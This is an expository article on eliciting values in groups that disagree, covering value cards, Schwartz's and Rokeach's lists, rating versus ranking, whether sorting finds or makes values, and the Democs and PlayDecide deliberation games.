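# Eliciting human values in groups that disagree: cards, games and shared ground

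## What it means to elicit values together

Value elicitation means getting people to state what matters to them in a form that others can record and compare. Researchers, teachers, designers and public bodies do it with surveys, decks of cards, board games and, since 2023, interviews by chatbots. Some of these methods involve one person at a time. Others bring together people who disagree about issues such as abortion or health spending and have them compare their answers, because people who oppose each other on a policy may care about some of the same things.

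For example, six residents of a small town might meet to discuss the health authority's plan to close the emergency department and put the money into a larger hospital forty minutes away. Three oppose the plan and three support it. A facilitator, who runs the session and keeps its rules without arguing for a side, gives each of them the same ten cards, each naming a value such as security, equality or tradition. They sort the cards alone, from most to least important, then lay them on the table and explain their choices. Four of the six, two from each side, rank security first or second. A retired driver who opposes the closure thinks of an ambulance that gets there in time, while a nurse who supports it thinks of a team that treats enough heart attacks to be good at it. The driver had assumed that the nurse cared mainly about the budget. No one changes sides, but the two of them can now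 look into which arrangement would save more lives.

The town is imaginary, but the procedure resembles real ones. In *Expressions of Values*, a card activity from the iCenter, a North American organisation for education about Israel, small groups start with two cards, Democracy and Security. Members tell each other what each value means in their own lives and look for cases where the two conflict. After two more cards are added, everyone ranks all four by personal priority and compares rankings. Near the end, they pick a policy issue that concerns them and identify which values influence their views on it. Leaders are instructed to make clear that the group need not reach a consensus.

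### Values, positions, preferences, norms and goals

A value is something a person treats as worth upholding in its own right and uses to judge options. Security is a value for the retired driver, who would apply it to decisions about policing or flood defences as readily as to this one. A position is a stand on a particular question, such as "keep the emergency department open".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". A resident who says they would rather have a night clinic than a shuttle bus has stated a preference but not the reason for it. The same encyclopedia's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as a group's rules about what its members may, must or must not do, which social pressure keeps in place. In an emergency department, for example,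 the sickest patients go first, and other patients will object if someone pushes ahead.

A goal is a state of affairs that someone wants to bring about, for instance waiting times under four hours by next winter. The line between goals and values is the least clear of these distinctions. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list of ten basic values many surveys use, describes values in *Understanding values* (2022) as desirable goals that transcend specific actions and situations. Unlike a waiting-time target, which the hospital can meet and cross off, a value such as security is never completed.

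*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) distinguishes values from other reasons for choosing. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, it defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, a person looking for a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend checks that the place is open and that it allows the intimacy the meeting needs. Only the second criterion is a value, because it concerns something the person wants to honour.

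The two accounts disagree about how broad a value is. For Schwartz, honesty is the same value at work, in sport and among friends, so researchers can compare people across issues and countries. Klingefjord and his co-authors think values depend heavily on context, and they want a card to record what a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice. On their view, "honesty" covers several distinct values. People agree more easily on broad words, so the choice between these accounts affects how much agreement researchers are likely to find in an exercise.

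### Why ask about values when the quarrel is over positions

Positions are poor evidence of the values behind them. In the hospital dispute, security supports both sides, and the position "keep it open" can rest on security, on equality (not everyone has a car) or on tradition (the town raised the money for the building). *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) gives a stronger example. Someone who picks protecting freedom of speech as the country's most important goal probably values openness and tolerance, but could also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government.

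People's positions also change with events. Schwartz cites work by Clarke and colleagues on a short survey battery that sorts people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "post-materialists", who put freedom and self-expression first. Replacing the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people were in each group. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. Finding out what people value therefore requires asking about it more directly.

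The practical argument comes from negotiation. A guide from the University of Utah describes two children who each want the whole of one piece of candy. If they argue only from those positions, either one child gets it all or they split it and both are unhappy. Following Fisher, Ury and Patton's *Getting to Yes*, the guide advises people to ask about the interests behind the positions, meaning "needs, desires, concerns, and fears". Values are a narrower category than interests and harder to satisfy. The health authority could meet residents' interest in getting to hospital by running a free bus, but a resident who thinks the closure is unfair to old people may not see the bus as an answer.

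Finding a shared value does not settle a dispute. In Schwartz's theory, people rank their values by importance, and almost any attitude involves several values, so the trade-off among them guides the choice. Two residents could endorse all ten cards and still disagree about the closure because one ranks security above tradition and the other does the opposite. The iCenter activity is based on the premise that people who disagree often share values but rank them differently. Schwartz adds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, but become aware of them when an action promotes one value they cherish and conflicts with another. This is a good reason to have people rank the cards, since they never have to choose between values if they can mark every one "very important".

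Other disputes are about power, and talking about values may not help much. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that their approach is not the best suited to situations that are fundamentally about one side winning and the other losing.

### Three aims

An exercise may aim to describe what people value, to help them understand each other, or to reach a decision. Organisers often want all three from one evening, but each aim calls for a different design.

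To describe what a group values, researchers need to ask enough people of the right kinds the same questions in the same words. For the European Social Survey, Schwartz proposed a 20-item values measure instead of his own 56-item questionnaire, because the questionnaire was too long and people with little schooling had trouble with it. Conversation interferes with this kind of measurement because people's rankings are no longer independent once they have heard one another. A fairly small intervention may also be enough to change an answer. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants spent up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed to act as a thinking partner. The value priorities they reported afterwards shifted towards personal concerns. The shift was temporary, but a survey taken before it faded would have recorded the shifted priorities as what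 people value.

When the goal is mutual understanding, the purpose of the exercise is to get people talking. They need time to tell the story behind a card, ask an opponent what a word means, and write a new card when none fits (the iCenter deck has blanks for this). They don't have to agree. However, the results are hard to compare, because if each table rewrites its cards, an analyst can learn very little from adding up the tables.

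A decision requires options, facts about them, and a rule for stopping, which the other aims can do without. In PlayDecide, a discussion card game, the players vote individually on a set of policy positions and then look for one the whole group can accept. *Play Decide*, by the British participation charity Involve, notes that the group may settle the matter by voting if they cannot agree. A deadline and a push towards a joint answer help a group finish, but they also give a lone dissenter a reason to keep quiet, which makes the result unreliable as a description of what the members value. Conversely, even a perfect survey showing that most of the town ranks security first would not settle which hospital the health authority should fund.

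The number of participants is a further constraint. Opinion polls reach many people with little or no dialogue, as the Open University notes in its teaching material on participation, while citizens' juries discuss issues in depth but include only a few people. Describing values first and discussing them afterwards, as the six residents did, partly resolves the clash between the two. The facilitator records each person's ranking before anyone speaks and can take a second one after the discussion.

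### A short history

The British psychologist William Stephenson introduced Q method in 1935. Each participant places a set of statements on a fixed grid, from least to most agreed with, and the analyst then looks for people with similar grids. Stephenson was interested in subjective viewpoints of every kind, and studying values became one use of the method.

Schools took up values in the 1960s. In 1966 the American psychologist Louis Raths, with Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon, published *Values and Teaching*, which launched the movement known as values clarification. Teachers were to help pupils find their own values without imposing any. *Brief history of Values Clarification* (Dabdoub, 2021) lists the seven criteria pupils used to test whether something was one of their values. They had to choose it freely, from among alternatives and after reflection, prize it, be willing to affirm it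 to others, and act on it repeatedly. On Raths's account, a person who chooses democracy but never acts on it has only a belief about democracy. This standard is demanding, and many of the cards people rank highest in a sorting exercise would not meet it.

In 1973 Simon and Howard Kirschenbaum reordered the list to begin with what pupils prize and renamed the criteria "processes". The processes were supposed to help pupils discover a choice, whereas pupils had used the criteria to check one they had already made. In every later format, it has remained difficult to tell whether an exercise finds values or helps to form them.

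The movement was so popular that the book sold nearly half a million copies, and Simon's handbook of classroom exercises sold even more. In 1978 Alan Lockwood reviewed more than ten studies and found no proven effect on pupils' self-esteem, self-concept or personal adjustment, and no evidence of an effect on their values. He also complained that he could not identify what the method was trying to achieve, which made it hard to evaluate. By the early 1980s the method was in disrepute, and Kirschenbaum later left it for character education. Dabdoub also reports Kirschenbaum's defence that the method had never been free of values, because a teacher who trains pupils to listen carefully to each other is teaching respect. A facilitator who insists that everyone gets a turn is also teaching respect.

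The social psychologist Milton Rokeach's 1973 survey, a standard instrument for researchers, has 36 values in two lists of 18. One list covers life goals, such as inner harmony, and the other covers modes of conduct, such as politeness. Respondents rank each list from most to least important. In a shorter classroom version, the University of Colorado's *Rokeach Values Survey*, students tick five values in each list and rank only those. Rokeach wanted the list to be reasonably comprehensive and universally applicable but, as Schwartz (1994) quotes him, did not yet claim to have achieved this. Schwartz later faulted the survey for omitting tradition and power, which is a serious gap in any exercise for people who disagree about either.

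Technology designers have their own approach to values, value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s. It takes account of human values systematically throughout the design of a product. Shahin, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering*, cite a review of 14 value-sensitive design methods. Card decks suited this work well. Urquhart and Craigon (2020), in *The Moral-IT Deck*, note that people can point at, group and sort cards, which gives a discussion a concrete focus. They list more than a dozen decks, including a 2012 one by Friedman and David Hendry, and tried their own deck of ethical questions in five workshops with 20 people. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026), 30 participants gave a set of cards pairing values with harms an average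 of 6.33 out of 7 for comprehensiveness, and one remarked that the cards "invite conversation". Such ratings show that people like working with cards, but they don't measure whether opponents understood each other any better.

Around 2000 the exercises moved into public policy. The New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, created the card game Democs in 2001 so that people could deliberate without experts in the room. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of participation methods, experts prepare the material beforehand in small pieces, so players need no preparation. PlayDecide followed with a similar approach. *PlayDecide basics* (2018), by Ecsite, the European network of science centres, reports more than 350 games in almost 30 languages. In the United States, CHAT (Choosing Healthplans All Together) gave groups a board of health benefits and too few markers to buy them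 all.

The newest format replaces the facilitator with a language model. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, who then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. Those judgements linked 85 value cards into a network called a moral graph. *AI and My Values* (2026) has a model infer people's values from casual conversation about their day, on the principle that actions and decisions in context reveal more than abstract self-description. The method calls for a human baseline to compare the inferences with, which is especially important because people never stated the values the model inferred.

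The table compares the main formats still in use. Sizes and times are typical, except those in the last row, which come from the 500-person study.

| Format | What participants do | Group size | Time | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach's survey | Rank two lists of 18 values | Any number, each alone | Under half an hour | An order of priorities for each person |
| Q sort | Place statements on a fixed grid | A few dozen per study, each alone | 30 to 60 minutes | Groups of people with similar viewpoints |
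| Value cards with discussion | Explain, rank and compare cards | Small groups | Flexible; more cards take longer | Personal rankings and a conversation, no joint answer |
| Design decks | Apply cards to a planned technology | Small workshop groups | One workshop | Risks, safeguards and trade-offs for the design |
| Democs | Read, discuss and cluster cards on an issue | About 6 | About 2 hours | Areas of agreement and individual views on policy |
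| PlayDecide | Discuss cards, vote, look for a shared position | 6 to 8 | 90 minutes | Individual votes and, where possible, a group response |
| CHAT | Spend limited markers on a board of benefits | About 8 to 15 | 2 to 3 hours | A benefit package for the group |
| Language-model interview | Answer a chatbot, edit a value card, compare values | 500, each alone | 15 minutes (median) | Value cards and a moral graph |

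## Designing the cards and the sorting task

The designer's choices about what the cards say, how many there are and what people do with them affect how much a group appears to agree. For example, two people can seem to share every value in a deck when they rate the cards, but hardly any when they rank them.

### What to print on a card

The simplest card carries one word, such as "freedom". People can sort dozens of these in a sitting, and few object to them, because each reader supplies the meaning. But two people could rank the same card first and mean different things by it. *The Use of Social Values* (Frost, 2006), a doctoral thesis from Cardiff University, quotes Rokeach's suggestion that American conservatives probably take freedom to mean a lack of restraint on individual initiative, while socialists take it to mean enough restraint to ensure greater equality for all.

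A short definition on each card narrows the meaning of the value. Felt and Frantz (2022), in *RESPONSE_ABILITY*, describe a deck that helps researchers talk about good scientific practice. Each card briefly explains a value, such as fairness, diligence or productivity, and people order the cards by how central each value is to their own research environment. The sorting instruction matters as much as the definitions, because a chemist may put productivity first when the laboratory rewards it, even if they personally care more about curiosity. To learn what people personally care about, a designer has to ask them to rank the cards by that instead.

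Definitions can also bias the sort. A card that defines fairness as equal shares leaves out people who think it's fair for those who contribute more to receive more, so the deck needs a second fairness card. Prompts are even riskier. The 14 cards in the BBC's *Value flash cards* pair an overview of each value with "How Might We" statements, which help product teams come up with ideas. These statements would get in the way in a group of opponents because they are written as if every value in the deck should be promoted.

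Q sorts use cards with full statements, such as "People without a car should be able to reach emergency care", which leave less for the reader to fill in than a single word does. But such statements tend to become positions. Anyone in the hospital dispute can see which side that card helps, and may sort it accordingly. Klingefjord and colleagues' cards are built from criteria for choosing, so they are neither single words nor slogans.

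Participants can also write cards themselves. Felt and Frantz supply blank cards for values the deck lacks, and so do Pazart, Vidal and colleagues (2011). *Card sorting*, their paper, is a good model of how to build a deck. It describes one used in hospitals and care homes in eastern France, where staff were deciding whether to treat life-threatening complications in patients with advanced Alzheimer's disease. The team drew a first list of considerations from the literature and from a brainstorming session in a palliative care team, tried it in three departments on the cases of six patients, and ended with 36 cards and two blank "jokers". Blank cards have one serious drawback, which is that only the person who wrote the card has sorted it. A designer who wants comparable results can collect new cards first, copy them, and deal the enlarged deck to everybody.

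Large decks need a limit on how many cards people sort. Pazart and colleagues had each staff member pick at most ten of the 36 cards and stack them with the most important on top, and a case took about 20 minutes. For the analysis, a card scored 10 for first place, 9 for second, and so on, and 0 if it was left out. This method is quick, but someone's eleventh choice scores 0, the same as a consideration they think is irrelevant.

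### Rokeach's and Schwartz's lists

Most designers start from an existing list. Shahin and colleagues compare six well-known models, one with 9 values and another with 58, and note that researchers do not all agree on the number of values. The lists also use different words for similar ideas. Schwartz's "achievement" is close to Rokeach's "a sense of accomplishment" and to "self-fulfilment" in a list from marketing research. A designer who mixes lists may include the same value twice and split its support between two cards.

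Rokeach divided values into life goals, which he called terminal values, and modes of conduct, which he called instrumental values. He thought people used instrumental values to attain terminal ones. According to Frost, Schwartz later found no evidence for the distinction in people's ratings, so a designer loses little by mixing the two lists.

Schwartz sorted values into ten groups by the motive behind them. The table lists the groups in their order around a circle, so the last row is next to the first. The example items come from the 23 that *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) took from Schwartz's survey.

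| Basic value | What a person with this value seeks | Items in the survey | Wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Wealth, social power | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Success, ambition | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Enjoyment | Pleasure | Between self-enhancement and openness |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Daring, a varied life | Openness to change |
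| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Freedom, creativity | Openness to change |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, social justice, protecting the environment | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to one | Helpfulness, honesty, loyalty | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion | Respect for tradition | Conservation |
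| Conformity | Restraint that avoids upsetting others | Obedience, self-discipline | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability | Family security | Conservation |

The order of values around the circle represents a claim about which ones people can pursue together. One action often serves two neighbouring values. For example, travelling alone to an unfamiliar country satisfies both stimulation and self-direction. Pursuing a value tends to get in the way of those on the opposite side. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere experience conflict between openness to change and conservation, and between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. He describes conflicts between specific values, such as power and universalism or tradition and hedonism, as near-universal.

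To test this, researchers have many people rate every item and compute how strongly each pair of items correlates across people. They then plot highly correlated items close together and check whether the ten values appear in the predicted order. Hanel and colleagues report a very similar structure in more than 80 countries. Schwartz later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. In *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012), he and his colleagues could tell all 19 apart in 15 samples from ten countries, with 6,059 people in total, and the predicted order "largely" held. *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* used forced choices instead of ratings, and its three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 participants, also supported the theory.

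An experiment by Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio, described by Frost, suggests that Schwartz's circle reflects more than which words have similar meanings. The researchers timed people's judgements of how important values were. The compatibilities and conflicts in the circle predicted the speed of those judgements, even after the researchers allowed for similarity of meaning.

These tests support a pattern across populations, but designers sometimes read more into it. A person who prizes freedom may still value security highly. The pattern also doesn't fix the number of cards, since 10 and 19 values both fit the circle and the best-worst studies found that another, animal welfare, could be added. Plain ratings may not show the conflicts between values. Julie Anne Lee and her co-authors point out that dissimilar values should correlate negatively or not at all if people discriminate between them,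 but that people who score everything highly push these correlations up. Researchers often deal with this by subtracting each person's average score from all of that person's answers, a method called centring, which is the subject of a paper by Borg and Bardi.

Organisers tend to overlook a baseline from the cross-cultural work. Across more than 50 countries, people on average rate benevolence, universalism and self-direction as most important, and power and tradition as least important. Country of origin accounts for only 2 to 12 per cent of the differences between individuals. If both sides of a local dispute put "helpfulness" near the top, that is the agreement we would expect between almost any two groups.

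### Values people have never had to defend

Maio and Olson (1998) proposed in *Values as truisms* that values are cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared and rarely questioned that people have few arguments ready for them. In their first experiment, participants' values changed after they analysed their reasons for holding them, which would be surprising if the values had already rested on reasons. In the second, values changed only among participants who had not been given supporting arguments. In the third, the effect appeared across a range of individual differences. Ratings made after the analysis also predicted people's related attitudes less well, but only among "high self-monitors", who adjust their behaviour to suit the company.

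*Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009) suggests how few reasons people can have for their values. The researchers gave 90 Cardiff students seven minutes to write down reasons. Students who explained why equality matters in choosing between a man and a woman for a senior job listed 4.6 reasons on average, while those who explained why they liked their favourite coffee-shop drink listed 8.2. The difference is striking, though the tasks are not quite equivalent because a drink has a taste, a temperature and a price to mention.

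A value can be important to someone who has few reasons for it. On Maio and Olson's account, as Frost summarises it, the importance comes from strong feelings and from memories of having acted on the value. When people have few reasons, asking "Why did you put that card first?" can change how they rank the cards, and it may also strengthen the value. Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001), in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, found that people who had thought about their reasons for equality afterwards behaved in a more egalitarian way. In Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), *The vulnerability of values to attack*, participants who had built up a defence of equality were less persuaded by a message against it than those who had prepared nothing.

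Haste may affect how people rate values, though the evidence is mixed. In one of Van Berkel's studies, people told to evaluate values superficially gave higher ratings to those that favour hierarchy, while their ratings of equality did not change. In another, tiring people out before they rated the values made no significant difference.

This is another reason to record a sort both before and after people speak. The first shows what people endorse without much thought, and the second shows what they endorse after trying to explain it. Neither is the more "real" answer, though an opponent would probably find it harder to talk someone out of the second.

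### One word, different instances

An instance of a value is a concrete act or situation that a person has in mind when naming the value. Hanel and colleagues asked whether people in different countries have the same instances in mind. In their first study, 189 people in Brazil, 214 in India and 227 in Britain, nearly all of them students, described situations in which a value mattered, including who was there and what they did. Each participant answered for only four of the 23 values, so most values had about 30 to 40 respondents per country.

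The researchers then looked for instances that at least half of the respondents in a country had mentioned. They found seven in Brazil, seven in Britain and none in India. In Brazil and Britain, for example, most people connected pleasure with spending time with friends and family. For 12 of the 23 values, no instance reached that threshold in any country.

Large differences between countries were also rare. The two largest were for throwing rubbish in a bin, which 62 per cent of Brazilians and 3 per cent of Indians mentioned as a way of protecting the environment, and art, which 57 per cent of Britons and 6 per cent of Indians mentioned as an instance of creativity. The Indian results deserve some caution, because those students answered in English and the researchers had trouble interpreting some of their answers. But language is unlikely to explain the lack of common instances within Brazil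 and Britain. Two people from the same university may well think of different things when they read the same card.

Their second study tested whether people recognise instances of a value that they would not have thought of themselves. For each of a series of situations, 427 Brazilian and 250 British students chose the value it promoted from a list of six or answered "don't know". An instance counted as matched only if students chose the right value clearly more often than any other. Brazilians matched 94 of 138 instances and Britons 110 of 137, including many that had come mainly from the other country. So people mostly agreed on which situations a value could cover, even though different ones came to mind first.

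There were a few exceptions. Among Brazilians, 84 per cent linked "living your own life and not following the crowd" to self-discipline, while 83 per cent of Britons linked it to freedom. These two values are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Hanel and colleagues also cite survey evidence that Turks value equality about as much as other Europeans do but endorse gender equality less. In Turkey, the two were slightly negatively associated.

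These studies compared students from different countries, not from different political camps. Still, there is little reason to expect opponents in a dispute to share more instances than classmates do.

Printing an example on the card may help, but a familiar example can change how people apply a value without changing the importance score that a card sort would record. In the Cardiff experiment about equality, some students gave reasons for treating men and women equally in a hiring decision, a familiar example, and others did the same for left-handers and right-handers. All then divided points between their own team and another, with an incentive to favour their own. On a scale from 0 (equal treatment) to 72 (maximum favouritism), students who had thought about men and women averaged 34. Those who had thought about handedness averaged 54, about the same as the 55 in a control group. Yet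 the three groups gave equality almost the same importance ratings, at 5.8, 5.6 and 5.5 out of 7.

It is safer to leave the example off the card and have people write their own on the back after sorting. A good question for this is the one from the first Hanel study, in which participants described a situation where the value matters, the people in it and what they do. The retired driver would then write about an ambulance, and the nurse would write about a practised heart team.

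### Rating, ranking, best-worst choice and paired comparison

In a rating task, people score each card separately. Soutar (2022) notes that ratings are easy, work with many items and allow negative scores. Schwartz's survey, for example, uses a scale from −1, "opposed to my values", to 7, "extremely important". The main disadvantage is that people rate nearly everything as important. Lee and her co-authors call this end-piling, because the answers pile up at one end of the scale.

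Ranking makes people choose between the qualities they value. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) compared rankings and ratings using data from the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey in the United States. Both methods put the valued qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole, but they gave different pictures of which qualities go together in people's minds.

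Negative correlations between the ranks of cards are at least partly due to arithmetic. Ranks always add up to the same total, so moving one card up pushes another down. If people rank four cards at random, the ranks of any two cards will have an average correlation of −1/3, even though the rankings don't reflect anyone's views. An analyst who uses rankings to show that two values conflict has to subtract that effect first.

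In *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) had the same people rank and rate 42 values, give their attitudes to 30 controversial issues, and judge whether 74 behaviours were acceptable. They then examined 36 links between a value and a related view, such as the link between valuing honesty and condemning a dishonest act. Although ranking demands more thought, ratings predicted the views better overall. The advantage appeared among people whose ratings made few or a moderate number of distinctions between values. A plausible explanation is that someone who holds six values equally dear has to invent an order for them, which doesn't help predict their views.

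Best-worst choice is less demanding than a full ranking. Participants see a few cards at a time and pick the most and least important. A card's score is the number of times they picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important. With four cards, these two picks determine the order of five of the six pairs, all except the middle two cards. Thirteen cards can be arranged in 13 sets of four so that every pair appears together exactly once, which requires 26 picks.

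Paired comparison shows people two cards at a time. Each choice is simple, but n cards make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four cards need 6 comparisons, ten need 45 and 36 need 630. Unlike a ranking, paired comparison can reveal circular answers, such as choosing freedom over security, security over tradition, and tradition over freedom. These answers are worth asking about, because each pair may have brought a different situation to mind.

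Suppose two residents in the hospital dispute, Ann and Ben, rate four cards out of 10. The ranks follow from their scores.

| Value | Ann's score | Ben's score | Ann's rank | Ben's rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 9 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Fairness | 8 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Security | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Tradition | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

If a score of 6 or more counts as holding a value, Ann and Ben share all four. The facilitator learns from this that neither of them dismisses anything the other cares about, which may surprise them both. But with a cut-off of 7 they share only fairness and security, and with a cut-off of 8 they share none. The scores also don't measure what either of them would give up.

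The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. It equals 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank and n is the number of cards. Here S is 18 and n is 4, so the correlation is 1 − 108/60, or −0.8. Ann and Ben order five of the six pairs of cards differently, and agree only that security comes before tradition. Their disagreement also fits Schwartz's circle, since Ann's top two cards lie towards openness and concern for others, and Ben's top two belong to conservation.

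The −0.8 does not show that Ann and Ben differ greatly in strength of feeling. Each step in either ranking stands for a single point on the scale, and if Ben swapped any two neighbouring cards, the correlation would become −1, −0.6 or −0.4, depending on the pair. The result could also be due to chance, since 4 of the 24 possible orders, or one in six, would put Ben at −0.8 or lower. Ranks also discard the level of the scores, so a third resident who gave the four cards 4, 3, 2 and 1 would correlate perfectly with Ann while caring much less about all of them.

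Someone could conclude from the ratings alone that the two sides share their values, or from the ranks alone that their world views clash. With about ten cards, there is little need to choose between rating and ranking. People can pick their most and least important cards and then rate the whole deck, which also tends to spread the scores. For the discussion afterwards, the BBC's *Card Sorting* guide usefully suggests removing a person's top card and asking which other values they would compromise on to get it back.

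### Does the sort find values or make them?

In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of assumptions that researchers make about people's values. At one end, people have a settled view on almost any question about what they value, and the researcher only has to ask clearly. At the other, they have a few basic values and must work out the rest on the spot. Researchers read too much into answers when they overestimate how settled people's views are, and discard answers that people have thought about for years when they underestimate it.

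*The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review by Paul Slovic, gathers evidence that preferences are not fully settled before people are asked about them. If they were, two equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking. In a study at a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The riskier bet had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average. People chose the two about equally often, but 87 per cent of those who chose the safer bet then asked a higher price for the riskier one.

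Economists tried to eliminate such reversals. Grether and Plott added incentives and controls for more than a dozen possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Two other studies in Slovic's review are closer to a value sort. In one, people chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67 per cent preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. In the other study, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer and also priced each. Of these people, 41 per cent chose the air but priced the computer higher. Slovic's explanation is that choosing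 leads people to look for good reasons, which favours the most prominent consideration, whereas pricing draws attention to money. If that carries over to cards, a forced choice may favour values that sound noble.

Wording and order also matter. In the survey about "materialists", changing a single item reclassified many people. Frost cites work by Seligman and Katz in which the importance people gave to a value such as the sanctity of life varied with the issue, for instance abortion or capital punishment. Frost also describes a study by Kristiansen and Zanna in which opponents and supporters of abortion differed over which values were relevant. This suggests that people sometimes choose values to justify a position they already hold. Krosnick and Alwin found in the 1984 General Social Survey that people choosing the most important qualities for a child from a printed list favoured those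 near the top. *Measuring labile values*, a report on poorly formed preferences, warns that the person running the session can also introduce random error, systematic error or unduly extreme judgements.

How much of this applies to value cards is debatable. Slovic's examples all involved weighing one good against another rather than sorting values, and a person can value both clean air and a good computer while being unsure how to trade them off. Slovic also ties construction to options that are complex and perhaps unfamiliar. "Honesty" is familiar, although the work on truisms suggests that people may know a value all their lives without examining it.

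The group-level results are also too consistent to be entirely a product of the task. Rankings and ratings give a similar overall order, and Schwartz's circle appears in ratings, forced choices and response times. But this consistency supports averages better than it supports individual rankings. A population's order of values can be stable while Ann's third and fourth places change from one week to the next, and people in a small group discuss individual rankings like Ann's.

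Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic accept the objection and offer a different reply. They say that because the elicitor helps to form the answer anyway, designers of environmental surveys should work "not as archaeologists" but "as architects, working to build a defensible expression of value". Such a designer gives people time, information and several ways of looking at the question, and judges the result by the process that produced it. This approach suits an exercise meant to build mutual understanding or reach a decision. It is less helpful for describing what a population valued beforehand, because the participants have been through a process that the rest of the population has not.

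### Checks before and after the session

The simplest check is a repeat sort, in which the designer has the same people sort the same deck a week or two later, without seeing their first result, and correlates each person's two sorts. If people agree with their own earlier sorts at about 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 between two opponents is about as high as anyone could expect, and a difference of one or two places means nothing. Decks of four cards are too small for this check because swapping two neighbouring cards lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, compared with 0.99 in a deck of ten.

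To check the wording of a doubtful card, the designer writes two versions, for instance "security" and "safety and order", and gives each participant one at random. If people rank the two versions clearly differently, reports should quote the exact wording instead of speaking of "security" in general. This test belongs in a pilot because most sessions have too few people for it. Even with 30 people per version, the share who put the card in their top three has to differ by about 25 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A pilot can also test the instruction by asking half the people to sort "for your life in general" and half "for the hospital decision".

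Other precautions take little effort. Shuffling each deck separately stops one card from always having the advantage of being on top. Having everyone both rate and rank the cards shows which conclusions depend on the method. If several people write the same value on their blank cards, the deck was missing that value.

A game in the Public Interest Research Centre's *Creating your own values map* can reveal misunderstandings before the sort begins. Five or more players lay the cards out on the floor, with similar values close together, and keep moving them until everyone is satisfied. They can then compare the layout with a map based on research. If half the players want "tradition" next to "family security" and half want it next to "obedience", the card needs a definition.

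## Card games that lead a mixed group to a common answer

Card sorting can end with each person having their own ranking. In Democs and PlayDecide, players go further and look for a course of action they can all accept. The cards in these games contain stories, facts and questions rather than the names of values. Players reveal their values when they explain why they chose a card.

### How Democs works

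*What are Democs?* (Walker, 2003) describes a kit on genetically modified (GM) crops, which the New Economics Foundation made for a British government debate about growing them commercially. About six players start with scenario cards that show the topic's dilemmas. In one scenario, a company wants to sell GM seed in Ruritania, an imaginary country that hopes to join the European Union. The agriculture minister consults the public by posting a notice for two weeks on a website that few people know about, and concludes that nobody objects.

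One player then deals out 36 fact cards in six categories. Over two rounds, each player reads out a card they think is important or asks a question, which someone else may be able to answer from their own hand. No one holds all the facts, so everyone has something to contribute, and asking a basic question is a normal part of the game. Next come issue cards, with questions such as whether clear labelling can give shoppers enough choice. Players pick two each, discuss them, and record the discussion by grouping related facts and issues on the table. Most kits end with a vote on three or four policy positions, although GM players could fill in the government's consultation questionnaire instead.

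Under the printed guidelines, players try to understand each other rather than persuade, and look for common ground. They should also notice when they feel surprised or confused, since this may mean that something they just heard conflicts with their beliefs or values.

### One PlayDecide kit from start to finish

Four European science centres adapted Democs into PlayDecide, and museums still write new kits for it. A recent one covers quantum technologies. The Deutsches Museum's *PlayDecide Quantum EN Instructions* describes a session of about 90 minutes for four to nine players and a facilitator.

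In the first five minutes, the facilitator explains the stages and the types of card. Each player gets a placemat with an introduction to the topic and space for initial thoughts. They also get a yellow card, which they can raise to pause the discussion if someone breaks the guidelines.

Players spend the next 30 minutes choosing one story card, two information cards and two issue cards that seem significant to them. According to one information card in the Deutsches Museum's *PlayDecide Quantum EN*, many quantum applications work only near absolute zero, which requires complex and expensive equipment. A player might choose this card because they worry that only rich countries will be able to afford the machines. The limit of five cards makes players decide what matters most to them. Players then take turns summarising their cards, so everyone has spoken before the argument starts.

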